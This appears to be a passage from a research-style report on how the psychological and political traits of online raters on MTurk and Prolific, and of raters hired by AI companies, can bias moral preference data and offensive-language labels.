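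Political outlook could explain some of the differences, because conservatives tend to give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, and Greenberg and colleagues did not ask their autistic participants about politics. A preregistered study by Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024), *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, measured political outlook in 205 autistic and 238 non-autistic adults on Prolific. After adjustment for age, gender and politics, autistic participants scored 0.24 points lower on a six-point scale for loyalty, authority and purity combined. They scored 0.16 points higher on fairness and about the same on care. Moving one step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale had a larger effect (0.31 points) than autism did.

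The adjusted figure is the right one for testing whether autism itself matters, but a dataset's average depends on the unadjusted gap, because autistic raters' politics also affect their ratings. Loustau and colleagues' autistic participants were more liberal, which would widen the gap to roughly 0.4 points. With a gap of that size, if autistic people's share of a rater pool exceeded their share of the population by 10 percentage points, the pool's average would fall by only about 0.04 points on the six-point scale.

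Children show a similar pattern, with one exception. Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, showed short illustrated stories to 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic children aged about 8 to 12. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the five foundations. But autistic children rated harmless oddities, such as eating soup with a fork, as worse, giving them an average of 8.5 out of 20 for badness, compared with 4.3 among non-autistic children. When they had called such an act bad, autistic children recommended punishment 77% of the time, and non-autistic children 32% of the time. The autistic children also had lower verbal ability scores, and these comparisons do not adjust for that.

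### Intention, character and outcome

Judging an accident means weighing an innocent intention against a bad result. Raters do this when a user confesses to having hurt a friend by mistake and they have to choose between an answer that offers reassurance and one that dwells on the damage. From earlier research, Patil and colleagues conclude that autistic people judge deliberate harm much as others do but judge accidental harm more harshly, though they note one study with conflicting results. Loustau and colleagues also cite conflicting findings on whether autistic people give less weight to intention. For autistic children, *Narrative discourse comprehension in Greek-speaking children with autism spectrum disorder* (2026) calls research on the link between understanding other minds and moral judgment "far from clear".

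In *Dual process in moral decision making in autistic adults without intellectual disability*, Rajerison, Desnavailles and colleagues (2025) presented six dilemmas to 30 autistic and 31 non-autistic adults and asked for decisions immediately and after 20 seconds of reflection. The groups mostly made the same decisions, except in their immediate responses to the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. They also differed in how acceptable they found an accidental harm, and they gave different justifications in four of the six dilemmas. As with Brewer and colleagues' participants, the groups seem to have reached similar verdicts through different reasoning, although people's stated reasons may not be what led them to a decision.

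Other researchers have asked whether autistic people judge others by their actions and disregard their character. In an earlier study, autistic young people did so more consistently than others when comparing a well-behaved child of bad character with a badly behaved child of good character. Bastan, Beck and Surtees (2024), in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, adapted the task for 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults of similar age, gender and reasoning ability. The groups did not differ significantly, though the study was only large enough to detect a big difference.

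Bastan and colleagues also tested the popular idea that autistic people are unusually logical. The autistic participants rated themselves as less intuitive than the other participants did, scoring 57 compared with 73 on a scale from 20 to 100. Yet on seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, they chose that answer more often (a median of four times, compared with two for the others). Raters' descriptions of their own thinking may therefore be a poor guide to how they judge. Bastan and colleagues suggest that the stereotype may have influenced how the autistic participants described themselves.

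### Deficit or difference

Researchers interpret these findings in two main ways. On the deficit reading, mature moral judgment depends on working out what other people think and feel. Many autistic people find this harder, so their judgments should go wrong when intentions matter, and they must be compensating somehow when their judgments look typical. Patil and colleagues take this view. In their autistic group, people who did better on non-verbal reasoning puzzles tended to reject the sacrifice more often, while non-autistic participants showed the opposite trend. They suggest that autistic participants were using their intellect to rigidly follow rules against harm. But they did not measure rule-following, and the same correlation would appear if people who thought carefully about the dilemma concluded that killing the man was wrong.

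Dempsey and colleagues defend the view that autistic people's moral judgment is different rather than deficient. They argue that researchers have often treated subtle differences as deficits, and that autistic people may develop moral judgment in a way that relies less on inferring what others think or intend. They also point out that non-autistic people misread autistic people's intentions too. Autistic adults helped to adapt the questionnaire for their study, and two of them advised on its design, recruitment and interpretation. Bastan and colleagues also consulted a committee of autistic people. Dempsey and colleagues suggest an explanation other than rigidity for the autistic children's harsher view of harmless oddities. Adults may often correct or punish autistic children for such behaviour, so the children expect others to be treated the same way.

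The deficit reading specifically predicts that autistic people will judge accidents more harshly, and several studies support this. It is also more useful when a judgment depends partly on a question of fact. If a story makes clear that someone meant no harm and a rater misses this, the rater has misread the story. The difference reading fits the rest of the evidence better. Giving less weight to loyalty or more to fairness isn't an error, and neither is judging a remark without consulting one's feelings. Most disagreements in preference data on contested moral questions reflect differences like these rather than mistakes of fact, so there is little reason to filter out autistic raters' judgments as noise.

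### ADHD

Evidence on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is limited, and researchers' predictions conflict. In *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD to test predictions*, Persson, Heilig and colleagues (2020) predicted that people with ADHD would rely more on gut reactions and so reject sacrifices more often. The review *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* (2019) predicted the opposite, because people with ADHD in one earlier study had relied more on weighing good and bad outcomes.

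Persson and colleagues tested 50 adults with ADHD who had never taken medication for it and 118 adults without ADHD. The ADHD group chose the utilitarian response 40% of the time and the other group 43%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 14 points lower to 7 points higher in the ADHD group, which rules out a very large difference but not a moderate one. The result may not apply to the many adults with ADHD who take medication. A pilot study, *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD* (Thomason, Gudjonsson and colleagues, 2014), found no difference in the level of moral reasoning between 22 adults with ADHD and 21 without. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* (2016) reported no known studies of judgments of accidental harm in people with ADHD.

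### What a diagnosis field can hide

A developer checking whether autism influences the data would probably add a yes-or-no question about diagnosis to the sign-up form. In the invented example above, the answers would show no difference between autistic and non-autistic raters, and the developer might reasonably drop the question. Dropping it would not distort the average if the autistic raters had the same rate of alexithymia as autistic people in general, because adding more of them would leave support for the sacrifice at 42%.

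The data become skewed if the job attracts an unusual subset of autistic people. If only 10% of the autistic raters had alexithymia instead of 50%, their average support would fall from 42% to 34%. Weighting the pool by diagnosis would not correct this, because the autistic raters would still differ from the autistic population they represent. A short alexithymia questionnaire would reveal the problem, as would a score for autistic traits if the recruits also had unusually many or few of those. The question about diagnosis also needs careful wording. Greenberg and colleagues counted only people who reported a formal diagnosis, while Loustau and colleagues also included people who were awaiting one or who identified as autistic.

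Recording both diagnosis and alexithymia may still not be enough. A statistical model that adds their effects together estimates one alexithymia effect for autistic and non-autistic raters alike, but Brewer and colleagues found a strong relationship in one group and none in the other. The model would need a separate effect for each group, and estimating these takes far more autistic raters than most datasets are likely to have.

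Agreement on one set of prompts also does not guarantee agreement on another. If some raters go by learned rules and others by their feelings, they will agree that nobody should say "I broke your phone on purpose", because the rule and the feeling lead to the same judgment. But they may disagree about a request that breaks a convention without upsetting anyone, as the children did about eating soup with a fork.

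## How online raters differ from the general population

Psychologists have recruited participants through MTurk and Prolific for years and have often compared them with national samples. These comparisons are the best available evidence on what online raters are like. They show clear differences in education, politics, religion, autistic traits, depression and life satisfaction. Some of these differences are smaller than they look because many people on MTurk answer questionnaires carelessly.

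### Age, education, politics and religion

The review *Inside the Turk* (Paolacci and Chandler, 2014) found that MTurk workers tended to be younger, better educated, more liberal and less religious than the public. In 2016, Walters, Christakis and Wright surveyed 984 American workers and compared them with national health surveys (*Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors*, 2018). Of the workers, 86% were under 50, compared with 55% nationally, and 50% had finished college, compared with 26%. Yet only 18% earned $75,000 or more, compared with 26% nationally.

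The MTurk pool may have changed a lot since then. About 56% of Walters and colleagues' workers were men. Kay (2025) recruited 400 American workers in April 2024 for *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, and 77% said they were men. Many of these workers also contradicted themselves on simple questions about their personality, so their answers about gender may be unreliable too.

Prolific offers a "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, tested it in late 2024 by giving the same survey to 1,510 Americans recruited with this option and 1,099 recruited by the polling company Ipsos, which also matched its sample to the census on region, education and income.

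| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| Average political outlook (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Vegetarian or vegan | 3% | 6% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

Prolific's quotas worked well for age and sex but less well for ethnicity. Its sample was 8% Hispanic, compared with 19% in the census figures. Ipsos is an imperfect benchmark because it also recruits through survey panels, and people who join panels may share traits that no quota covers. The gap between Prolific participants and the public could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

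There is less evidence on the Big Five, and it is older. Paolacci and Chandler cite studies in which MTurk workers were less extraverted than students and people recruited locally, and some evidence that they were less emotionally stable. They give no figures for agreeableness, the Big Five trait with the most consistent link to answers in sacrificial dilemmas. A 2021 post on the University of Michigan's CPS Blog describes research in which people who had completed more surveys scored lower on openness. According to the post, face-to-face surveys may also have a personality skew, because some kinds of people are more willing than others to let an interviewer in.

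### Autistic traits

The most detailed comparison for a psychological trait is by Wu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Variability and stability of autistic traits in the general population*. They pooled data from 2,332 people recruited through Prolific and MTurk and 494 participants in laboratory studies at the California Institute of Technology. Everyone completed the same 65-item questionnaire about their social life, interests and habits.

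The online group scored about 19 points higher (95% confidence interval 16.3 to 21.3), or 0.64 standard deviations. That is about two-fifths of the distance between the questionnaire's usual cut-offs for mild to moderate autism (69) and severe autism (114). The online group scored higher on all 65 items, and significantly higher on 64. Some of the largest differences were on statements about solitude, such as "I would rather be alone than with others." But the group also scored higher on restricted interests and repetitive behaviour, which have less to do with being sociable.

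Wu and colleagues suspect that people choose the kind of study that suits them. Someone who finds company tiring, or has trouble getting a job outside the home, has good reason to sign up for paid online tasks, while outgoing people may be happier to visit a laboratory and talk to strangers.

The difference may not really be about autism, because the online group also reported more social anxiety, general anxiety and depression. Adjusting for these symptoms, age, gender and the date of testing shrank the difference from about 19 points to 6. Whether someone took part online or in person explained 5.8% of the variance in scores when it was the only variable in the model, but 1.1% when the model included all the others. The 1.1% rose to 3.0% when Wu and colleagues left out social anxiety, and to 4.9% when they left out all three kinds of symptom.

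The adjustment may remove too much. The item with the largest difference is about whether people are more tense in social settings than when alone, and it could just as easily appear in a social anxiety questionnaire. Either way, a dataset's average again depends on the unadjusted difference.

But the overlap with anxiety affects what a developer should expect from such a pool. *Phenotypical divergence between self-reported and clinically ascertained autism* compared adults with a confirmed autism diagnosis to people who reported many autistic traits but had no confirmed diagnosis. In a task where participants interacted with fictional characters, both groups liked the characters less than people with few autistic traits did, but only the diagnosed group was also less friendly towards them. The research on diagnosed adults in the previous section may therefore be a poor guide to how a pool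 with raised scores will judge.

The scores are fairly stable over time, which a temporary mood would not explain. Wu and colleagues invited online participants to repeat the questionnaire about three years later, and 203 gave usable answers both times. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.73. It was 0.80 among 44 laboratory participants, but the difference was not significant.

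The laboratory group is not a sample of the general public either. If people who volunteer for laboratory studies are unusually sociable, the public's average level of autistic traits lies somewhere between those of the two groups. If it lies halfway, the online pool is about 0.32 standard deviations above the public, not 0.64. If autistic traits have a correlation of 0.1 with the answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question, the smaller skew would move the result by about 1.6 percentage points and the larger one by about 3.2. The 0.1 is an assumption, since most studies of autism and moral judgment are too small to give a reliable figure.

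### Depression and life satisfaction

Researchers can make a better comparison for depression, because the US government regularly gives a nine-item depression questionnaire to a representative sample of the population. In October 2018, Ophir, Sisso and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to American MTurk workers (*The Turker Blues*, 2020). After they removed everyone who had failed an attention check or had a suspicious internet address, 11.0% of the remaining 1,461 workers met the questionnaire's criterion for major depression, compared with 3.6% of the 5,134 people in the national survey.

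Government interviewers conducted the national survey in people's homes, and admitting to hopelessness is probably harder face to face than on an anonymous web page. Ophir and colleagues suggest that the national figure may therefore be too low. They also asked about medication, which they think people report more accurately. Of the MTurk workers, 15.5% had recently taken antidepressants or mood stabilizers, compared with 7.1% in the national survey. The gap is still large, but the MTurk rate is closer to double the national rate than triple.

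Ophir and colleagues offer two other explanations. Working from home may attract people who are already depressed or socially anxious, or long hours of solitary, repetitive tasks may make people depressed. The distinction hardly matters for a dataset, since the pool contains more depressed people in both cases.

MTurk workers also report lower life satisfaction than the general population. In the USC Schaeffer Center's *Are MTurk Participants as Happy as the Rest of Us?*, participants rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best. The 933 MTurk workers averaged 5.3, compared with 6.9 for a representative internet panel and 7.1 for a Gallup telephone poll. The researchers also reanalysed another team's data and again found an average of 5.3 on MTurk, against 6.8 in two other samples. The gap is well over the 0.93 rungs between disabled people and everyone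 else in the Gallup poll. One possible reason is that MTurk workers answer while at work, when people tend to be less happy.

These results show how much a pool can differ from the public on a trait even when nobody selected raters for it, though they don't show whether unhappy raters judge moral questions differently.

### Why matching demographics need not match traits

In most of the studies that checked, demographics such as age and education explained very little of these differences. Developers are therefore unlikely to correct them by choosing or weighting raters to match the census.

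Ophir and colleagues estimated that differences in the characteristics they measured explained 42.7% of the gap in depression between the two samples. (The Association for Psychological Science's *MTurk Workers Are More Depressed* quotes the figure in the published version as "approximately half".) Gender, age, income, education and employment together explained only about 4% of the gap. Physical health explained another 4%, and sleep, exercise and time spent sitting explained more than a third. Poor sleep is a symptom of depression, and depressed people often move less, so the lifestyle variables may partly measure depression itself.

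Demographics explain only a small share of the gap because their effects partly cancel. MTurk workers are younger than the public, and younger people are more often depressed, which explains about 17% of the gap. But they are also better educated, and better-educated people are less often depressed, which narrows the gap. Weighting this pool by education alone would therefore raise its estimated rate of depression. If the 4% applied directly to the 7.4-point gap (11.0% versus 3.6%), full demographic weighting would remove only about 0.3 points.

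Walters and colleagues found much the same with a two-item screening questionnaire. After adjustment for sex, race, education, income and employment, MTurk workers were 2.26 times as likely as the national sample to screen positive for depression. Workers in their thirties and forties were more than three times as likely as their peers to screen positive, but those aged 50 and over were less likely than their peers to do so. Weighting the few older workers to match their share of the public would bring the pool's average closer to the national one, but workers in both age groups would still differ from their peers as much as before.

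Demographics explained none of the gap in life satisfaction. The gap was widest among people on low incomes, so weighting a pool towards poorer workers could enlarge it.

Pauketat and colleagues found the same problem when they surveyed people's moral concern for AI systems. On their index of moral concern, the Prolific sample averaged 2.51 and the Ipsos sample 2.94. Age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI, among other characteristics, explained only 4.3% of the gap, or about 0.02 points out of 0.43. On a second index, which measured how much people attribute minds to AI systems, the Prolific sample scored 5 points lower, although its characteristics predicted that it would score about 2 points higher. Even after the researchers weighted both samples to match the census, the samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported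 a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample.

This result is the most relevant to preference data because the survey measured moral views directly. It can't show which sample is closer to the public, but the two samples gave different answers even though they had roughly the same mix of ages, sexes and ethnicities.

People who sign up for online tasks are not typical of their demographic group. A 30-year-old graduate who spends evenings on Prolific may be more solitary than other graduates of the same age. Online raters may also spend their time differently. Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer (2025) collected time diaries from 136 MTurk and 156 Prolific participants and found that they did less housework and care work, and travelled less, than respondents to the national time-use survey. Census weights correct the proportion of 30-year-old graduates in the pool, but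 they don't make those graduates representative of their group. Post-stratification therefore removes a trait skew only to the extent that the trait varies with the characteristics used for weighting.

### How the pool varies from task to task

The people who do a particular job differ from the full set of people registered on a site because workers choose from a long list of tasks. Paolacci and Chandler cite evidence that the mix of people who choose a task depends on the time of day, how complex the task is and whether someone has mentioned it in a workers' forum. Better-paid tasks attract more workers, and most participants start soon after a task appears, so the time a developer posts a job may affect who rates it. The pool also changes over time. Walters and colleagues cite an estimate that almost a quarter of MTurk workers leave and are replaced every three months.

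Some workers also do far more than others. In Paolacci and Chandler's records, about 10% of workers had completed 41% of the tasks, which is about six times as many per person as the rest. Because a rater pool is made up of judgments rather than people, these busy workers' traits affect its makeup more. Suppose they average half a standard deviation below the rest in openness, which fits the direction of the finding that frequent survey-takers score lower. They would lower the average by 0.05 standard deviations if each worker were counted once, but by about 0.2 if each judgment were.

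Experience may also matter because it makes raters familiar with the questions. Paolacci and Chandler found that busy workers were more familiar with classic experiments, including trolley problems. Someone who has answered the footbridge dilemma a dozen times may repeat a remembered answer instead of thinking it through again, and may do the same when a chatbot prompt resembles it.

### Careless answers and false claims

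All these comparisons depend on people answering honestly and with some attention. Kay tested this with 27 pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were negatively correlated on Prolific and on Connect, a similar site, but 26 of the 27 were significantly positively correlated on MTurk. The correlation between the two statements about talking was −0.48 on Prolific and 0.46 on MTurk.

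Careless people often give the same answer to many statements in a row, or alternate between "agree" and "strongly agree", so they can appear both to talk a lot and to talk rarely. This can make the correlations positive, whereas random answers would bring them towards zero. In Kay's open MTurk sample, nearly half of the participants had a positive correlation across the pairs, while nobody in the Prolific sample did.

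Standard precautions did not solve the problem. Kay excluded the 47% of workers who answered too fast, gave long runs of the same answer or missed instructions hidden in the survey. Among the remaining workers, two-thirds of the pairs were still positively correlated. A second sample, limited to experienced workers with approval rates above 95%, had the same 26 positive pairs before screening. After the same checks removed 61% of these workers, about a quarter of the pairs remained positive.

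Some of the answers may have come from software. In the open MTurk sample, 37% said yes when asked whether they were a large language model. A careless person would also type "yes" without reading the question, so the figure is not an estimate of how many were bots. OConnel et al. (2025) judged that only 43% of 345 Prolific participants gave high-quality data, compared with 10% of 354 MTurk participants.

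Careless answers make unusual traits look common. On a depression questionnaire, most people score near the bottom, so anyone who picks answers at random lands closer to the middle and may pass the cut-off. In October 2018 data from Ophir and colleagues, 55% of inattentive workers appeared to have major depression, compared with 11% of attentive ones. The researchers suspect that careless answers also inflated earlier findings that about half of MTurk workers have clinical levels of social anxiety.

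They can also create a correlation between a trait and a moral judgment. Most people score low on psychopathic traits, so a person who answers at random looks unusually callous. In the CNI dilemmas, the same person would choose to act about half the time in every version, which gives a sensitivity to norms of zero. Suppose that careful participants average 2 on a five-point psychopathy scale and 0.4 in sensitivity to norms, while careless ones average 3 and 0. Within each group the two measures are unrelated and have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2. If 10% of the sample is careless, the correlation in the whole sample is

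r = 0.10 × 0.90 × (3 − 2) × (0 − 0.4) / (0.583 × 0.233) ≈ −0.26,

where 0.583 and 0.233 are the standard deviations once the groups are mixed. The trait would appear to weaken people's respect for moral rules, although it had no effect on anyone.

This is more than half the size of the pooled correlation of −0.45 that Gawronski and Ng report, and many of the studies they pooled used MTurk or Prolific. Careless answers may have exaggerated the link with norms in some samples, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Random answers would also make people look insensitive to consequences, and the pooled correlation for sensitivity to consequences was only −0.15. The Chinese students, who did not come from either site, also showed the link with norms but none with consequences.

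False claims of eligibility are a different problem, because the people who make them may be paying close attention. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four MTurk studies in which a substantial number of participants misrepresented themselves to qualify. When researchers look for a rare group, impostors can make up a large share of the sample, even if most people are honest. For example, if a study admits only autistic people, 2% of workers on the site are autistic, and 3% of the others would lie to get in, then for every 1,000 workers, 20 would truthfully say they are autistic and about 29 would say so falsely. About 60% of the "autistic" participants would not be autistic.

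Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study for people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 MTurk workers began it, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who left may have been eligible but unwilling to make the effort.

Raters have an incentive to lie about a trait when getting paid depends on having it. A developer can largely remove this incentive by asking every rater the same questions and hiring them regardless of their answers, but recruiting extra autistic raters to fill a quota reintroduces it.

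### What remains after screening

The gap in depression shrinks when inattentive workers are screened out, but it does not disappear. In Ophir and colleagues' first sample, 18.5% of all workers met the criterion for major depression, compared with 12.9% of those who passed every attention check. In the second sample, 11.0% of attentive workers met it. The strongest evidence that the gap is real is workers' reported use of psychiatric medication, which hardly varied with attentiveness.

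Wu and colleagues also screened their data before comparing autistic traits, removing 18% of online and 16% of laboratory participants. Kay's results suggest that such checks may leave many careless workers in an MTurk sample, and about a third of Wu and colleagues' online participants came from MTurk. But carelessness does not explain why the largest differences concerned social unease and being alone. It would also make answers less consistent over time, yet items with more stable answers tended to show larger differences between the groups (r = 0.36 across the 65 items). Comparing the laboratory group with Prolific participants alone would be a cleaner test.

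The demographic and political differences on Prolific are also hard to attribute to careless answering, since Kay's participants there mostly answered consistently. The older personality findings from MTurk are less certain. Paolacci and Chandler judged MTurk's data to be good in 2014, but its quality seems to have fallen sharply afterward. In two surveys that Ophir and colleagues ran a few months apart in 2018, the share of workers with suspicious IP addresses rose from 9% to 26%.

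Careless raters are a problem for preference data even where they do not distort the measurement of traits. A rater who chooses between A and B at random pulls the result towards 50%, whatever their traits. Developers often remove raters who give inconsistent answers. This reduces the noise, but it can also change the pool's makeup if some kinds of careful people look inconsistent.

### Raters hired by AI companies

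The studies above describe people who take surveys on research sites. AI companies have used some of the same sites, but they also hire through contractors and usually select their raters more carefully.

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes about 40 contractors hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters of those nineteen were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not personality, neurodivergence, politics or religion. In the same year, Anthropic described using workers from MTurk and Upwork to compare answers from its early assistant.

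The trait profile of MTurk or Prolific at best describes who applies for such work. Screening applicants for agreement with the researchers' own labels, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, selects people by their judgments, so it can reduce, enlarge or reverse a trait skew. For instance, if the researchers' labels gave unusual weight to following rules, the screening would tend to exclude applicants with strong psychopathic traits, even if such people were more common on the site than in the general population.

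A small pool can also be unrepresentative by chance. If a company picked 40 raters at random from the whole population, their average on any trait would typically differ from the population average by about 0.16 standard deviations (1/√40). If four of them did 41% of the work, as on MTurk, the typical difference would be about 0.23.

Developers who need judgments on medicine, law or programming may pay specialists instead. Specialists are less likely to answer at random and better at spotting factual mistakes, but a pool of doctors and lawyers differs from the public in education even more than the Prolific sample does. If the same specialists also judge whether the dying father's daughter should help him, their expertise doesn't make their answers more representative of the public's view. The figures from MTurk and Prolific also don't indicate how agreeable, anxious or religious these specialists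 are.

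## Rater traits in the labelling of offensive language

Online platforms find abusive posts with classifiers trained on examples that people have labelled as offensive, hateful or toxic. Labelling these examples is more like rating chatbot answers than judging trolley dilemmas is, because raters judge a series of texts that other people wrote. In most of these datasets, a handful of raters judge each post, and their average or majority verdict is treated as the correct label. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested how far such verdicts depend on the raters' own beliefs.

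### Who finds which posts offensive

In the first of two studies, Sap and colleagues asked 641 American MTurk workers, selected for a mix of races and political views, to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Five were harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. The other five, including a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearing not aimed at any group.

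The workers also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes: support for free speech even when it is hateful, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs (denying racial inequality or resenting minorities), traditionalism, linguistic purism (the belief that there is one correct English), empathy and altruism. The table gives each attitude's correlation with workers' average ratings. A dash means that Sap and colleagues reported no significant link.

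| Rater characteristic | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Conservative outlook | −0.44 | 0.08 (p < 0.075) | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
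| Linguistic purism | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

The correlations for anti-Black posts are much larger than those for most traits in earlier sections. Racist beliefs explain about 33% of the variance in workers' average racism ratings, while psychopathic traits explain under 3% of the variance in sacrificial judgments, based on the pooled correlation.

In the second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling, 173 raters labelled 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. The study measured each attitude with a single question instead of a full scale. Raters with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (coefficient −0.13) and less racist (−0.19). These coefficients aren't directly comparable with the correlations in the table, but single questions and more varied posts would probably weaken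 the link between beliefs and ratings.

The results for AAE were clearer in the second study, where posts could also contain swearing and slurs. Conservative raters found AAE posts more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21). The difference was larger (0.47) for racism ratings of posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters regard any mention of race as racist, and that others mistake features of the dialect for obscenity.

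### Attitudes, demographics and the makeup of the pool

Some of the large correlations arise because the questionnaire and the task overlap. One of the anti-Black posts says that racism against Black people "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to what the racist beliefs scale measures. Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. The finding matters just as much for a dataset, because a pool with many such raters will produce lower racism ratings. But the overlap makes the correlation a poor guide to how strongly a more general trait, such as agreeableness, would affect the same labels. Empathy and altruism are closer to personality traits, and their correlations with the racism ratings were 0.29 and 0.44.

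Ratings differed less by demographics than by racist beliefs. On average, Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white workers rated them 3.59. Given the makeup of the sample, that gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, and the gap between women and men is equivalent to about 0.16. The same ratings correlated with racist beliefs at −0.51. Weighting a pool by race and gender would therefore leave most of a skew in racist beliefs uncorrected, unless those beliefs differed sharply by race or gender.

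A pool that leans to the left should find anti-Black posts more offensive than the public does, and swearing less offensive. In the comparison by Pauketat and colleagues described earlier, Prolific participants were 0.31 points more liberal than the Ipsos sample on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation on that scale is about 1.1 points, which is an assumption, the gap is 0.28 standard deviations. Multiplying by the correlations for offensiveness gives

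anti-Black posts: −0.28 × −0.37 ≈ +0.10 standard deviations

swearing: −0.28 × 0.17 ≈ −0.05 standard deviations.

If the public is evenly split on a yes-or-no label, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations changes the share of "yes" labels by about 4 percentage points. The shift for a single post would be smaller, because the correlations are for averages over five posts.

Sap and colleagues cite hate speech datasets whose creators deliberately chose crowdworkers with liberal views, and others whose creators gave raters a detailed definition of toxicity. Either step could reduce disagreement among raters, but earlier research still found bias against African American English in some of these datasets.

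Sap and colleagues also looked for signs of rater attitudes in a finished system. They compared toxicity scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool, with the racism ratings from their second study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them (p = 0.056 for the difference). For AAE posts, the scores matched the ratings of traditionalists and linguistic purists better than those of other raters.

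Sap and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts, as people with racist beliefs do. The correlations don't establish this, because they measure how similarly the tool and the raters order posts, not whether the tool's scores are too low. If people low in racist beliefs gave nearly every anti-Black post a high rating, their ratings would vary little, and any tool would have trouble matching the order. The comparison, which Sap and colleagues describe as a pilot study, also doesn't show who labelled Perspective's training data.

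All their raters were American, but Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 4,309 people in 21 countries for *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They found substantial differences between cultural regions in what people consider offensive. Differences in how much people cared about two moral foundations, care and purity, helped to explain the regional gaps. That evidence is correlational, so something else that varies between regions could influence both moral concerns and ratings. But if moral concerns do influence ratings, a pool with the right number of raters from each country could still be skewed, because online workers' moral concerns may not be typical of their country.

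### Big Five traits and labels

Evidence on personality is thinner. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) gave 170 people, mostly from Prolific, one hateful and one neutral social media post. Participants rated the posts on 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence", and completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Sang and Stanton reduced the statements to 13, which measured five aspects of hate speech, including violence, fear of a group and groundless accusations. They split participants at the median of each trait and compared the two halves. Response patterns differed with all five traits and with age.

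*P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026), a larger and more recent dataset, gives less reason to expect strong effects. It contains 28,775 annotations by 543 British and American Prolific workers, who labelled comments from YouTube, Reddit and Instagram. The Big Five traits correlated only weakly with workers' choice of labels. More open people were slightly more likely to label a comment as sharing knowledge, and more conscientious people were slightly more likely to label one as offering support. The platform a comment came from mattered more than any characteristic of the rater.

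However, P1SCO tests offensiveness only indirectly, because its labels describe ten social functions of a comment, such as giving support, showing trust or expressing conflict. Recognizing that a comment offers support calls for less moral judgment than deciding whether it is hateful. Both studies also used ten-item personality questionnaires, whose noise would make any real relationship look weaker than it is.

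### Judging differently and using a scale differently

Sang and Stanton's result is easy to misread as showing that, for example, conscientious people find hateful posts more violent. Two people can give a post different ratings because they disagree about it, or because one of them uses higher numbers for everything. To tell these apart, researchers test for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. The usual model is

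rating = τ + λ × judgment + error,

where the judgment is how violent the person actually thinks the post is. The intercept τ is the rating that the person gives when the judgment is zero, and the loading λ is how much the rating rises for each unit of judgment. Suppose that two groups both judge a post's violence at 2 and have a λ of 1, but τ is 1 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. Their average ratings will be 3 and 3.5, although they agree about the post.

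Researchers add one restriction at a time and check whether the model fits significantly worse:

1. Configural invariance: the same statements measure the same aspects in both groups.
2. Weak invariance: the loadings are also equal.
3. Strong invariance: the intercepts are also equal. Only now does a difference in average ratings reflect a difference in judgment.
4. Strict invariance: the random error is also equally large in both groups.

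Most of the failures that Sang and Stanton found were at the fourth step, which requires equal error across groups. For age, the model fitted about equally well with equal loadings and intercepts, and became significantly worse only at this step. Ratings were therefore more scattered in one age group than in the other after allowing for the raters' judgments, but this doesn't mean that older people found the post more or less hateful. Only 27 of the 170 participants were outside the youngest age group, so even the difference in scatter is uncertain.

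Conscientiousness is a partial exception, since equal intercepts also made the model for violence fit slightly worse (p = 0.047). With five traits and several aspects of hate speech to test, chance could easily produce a result that weak. The difference in error was clearer (p = 0.003), but it may simply arise because less conscientious people answer questionnaires less carefully.

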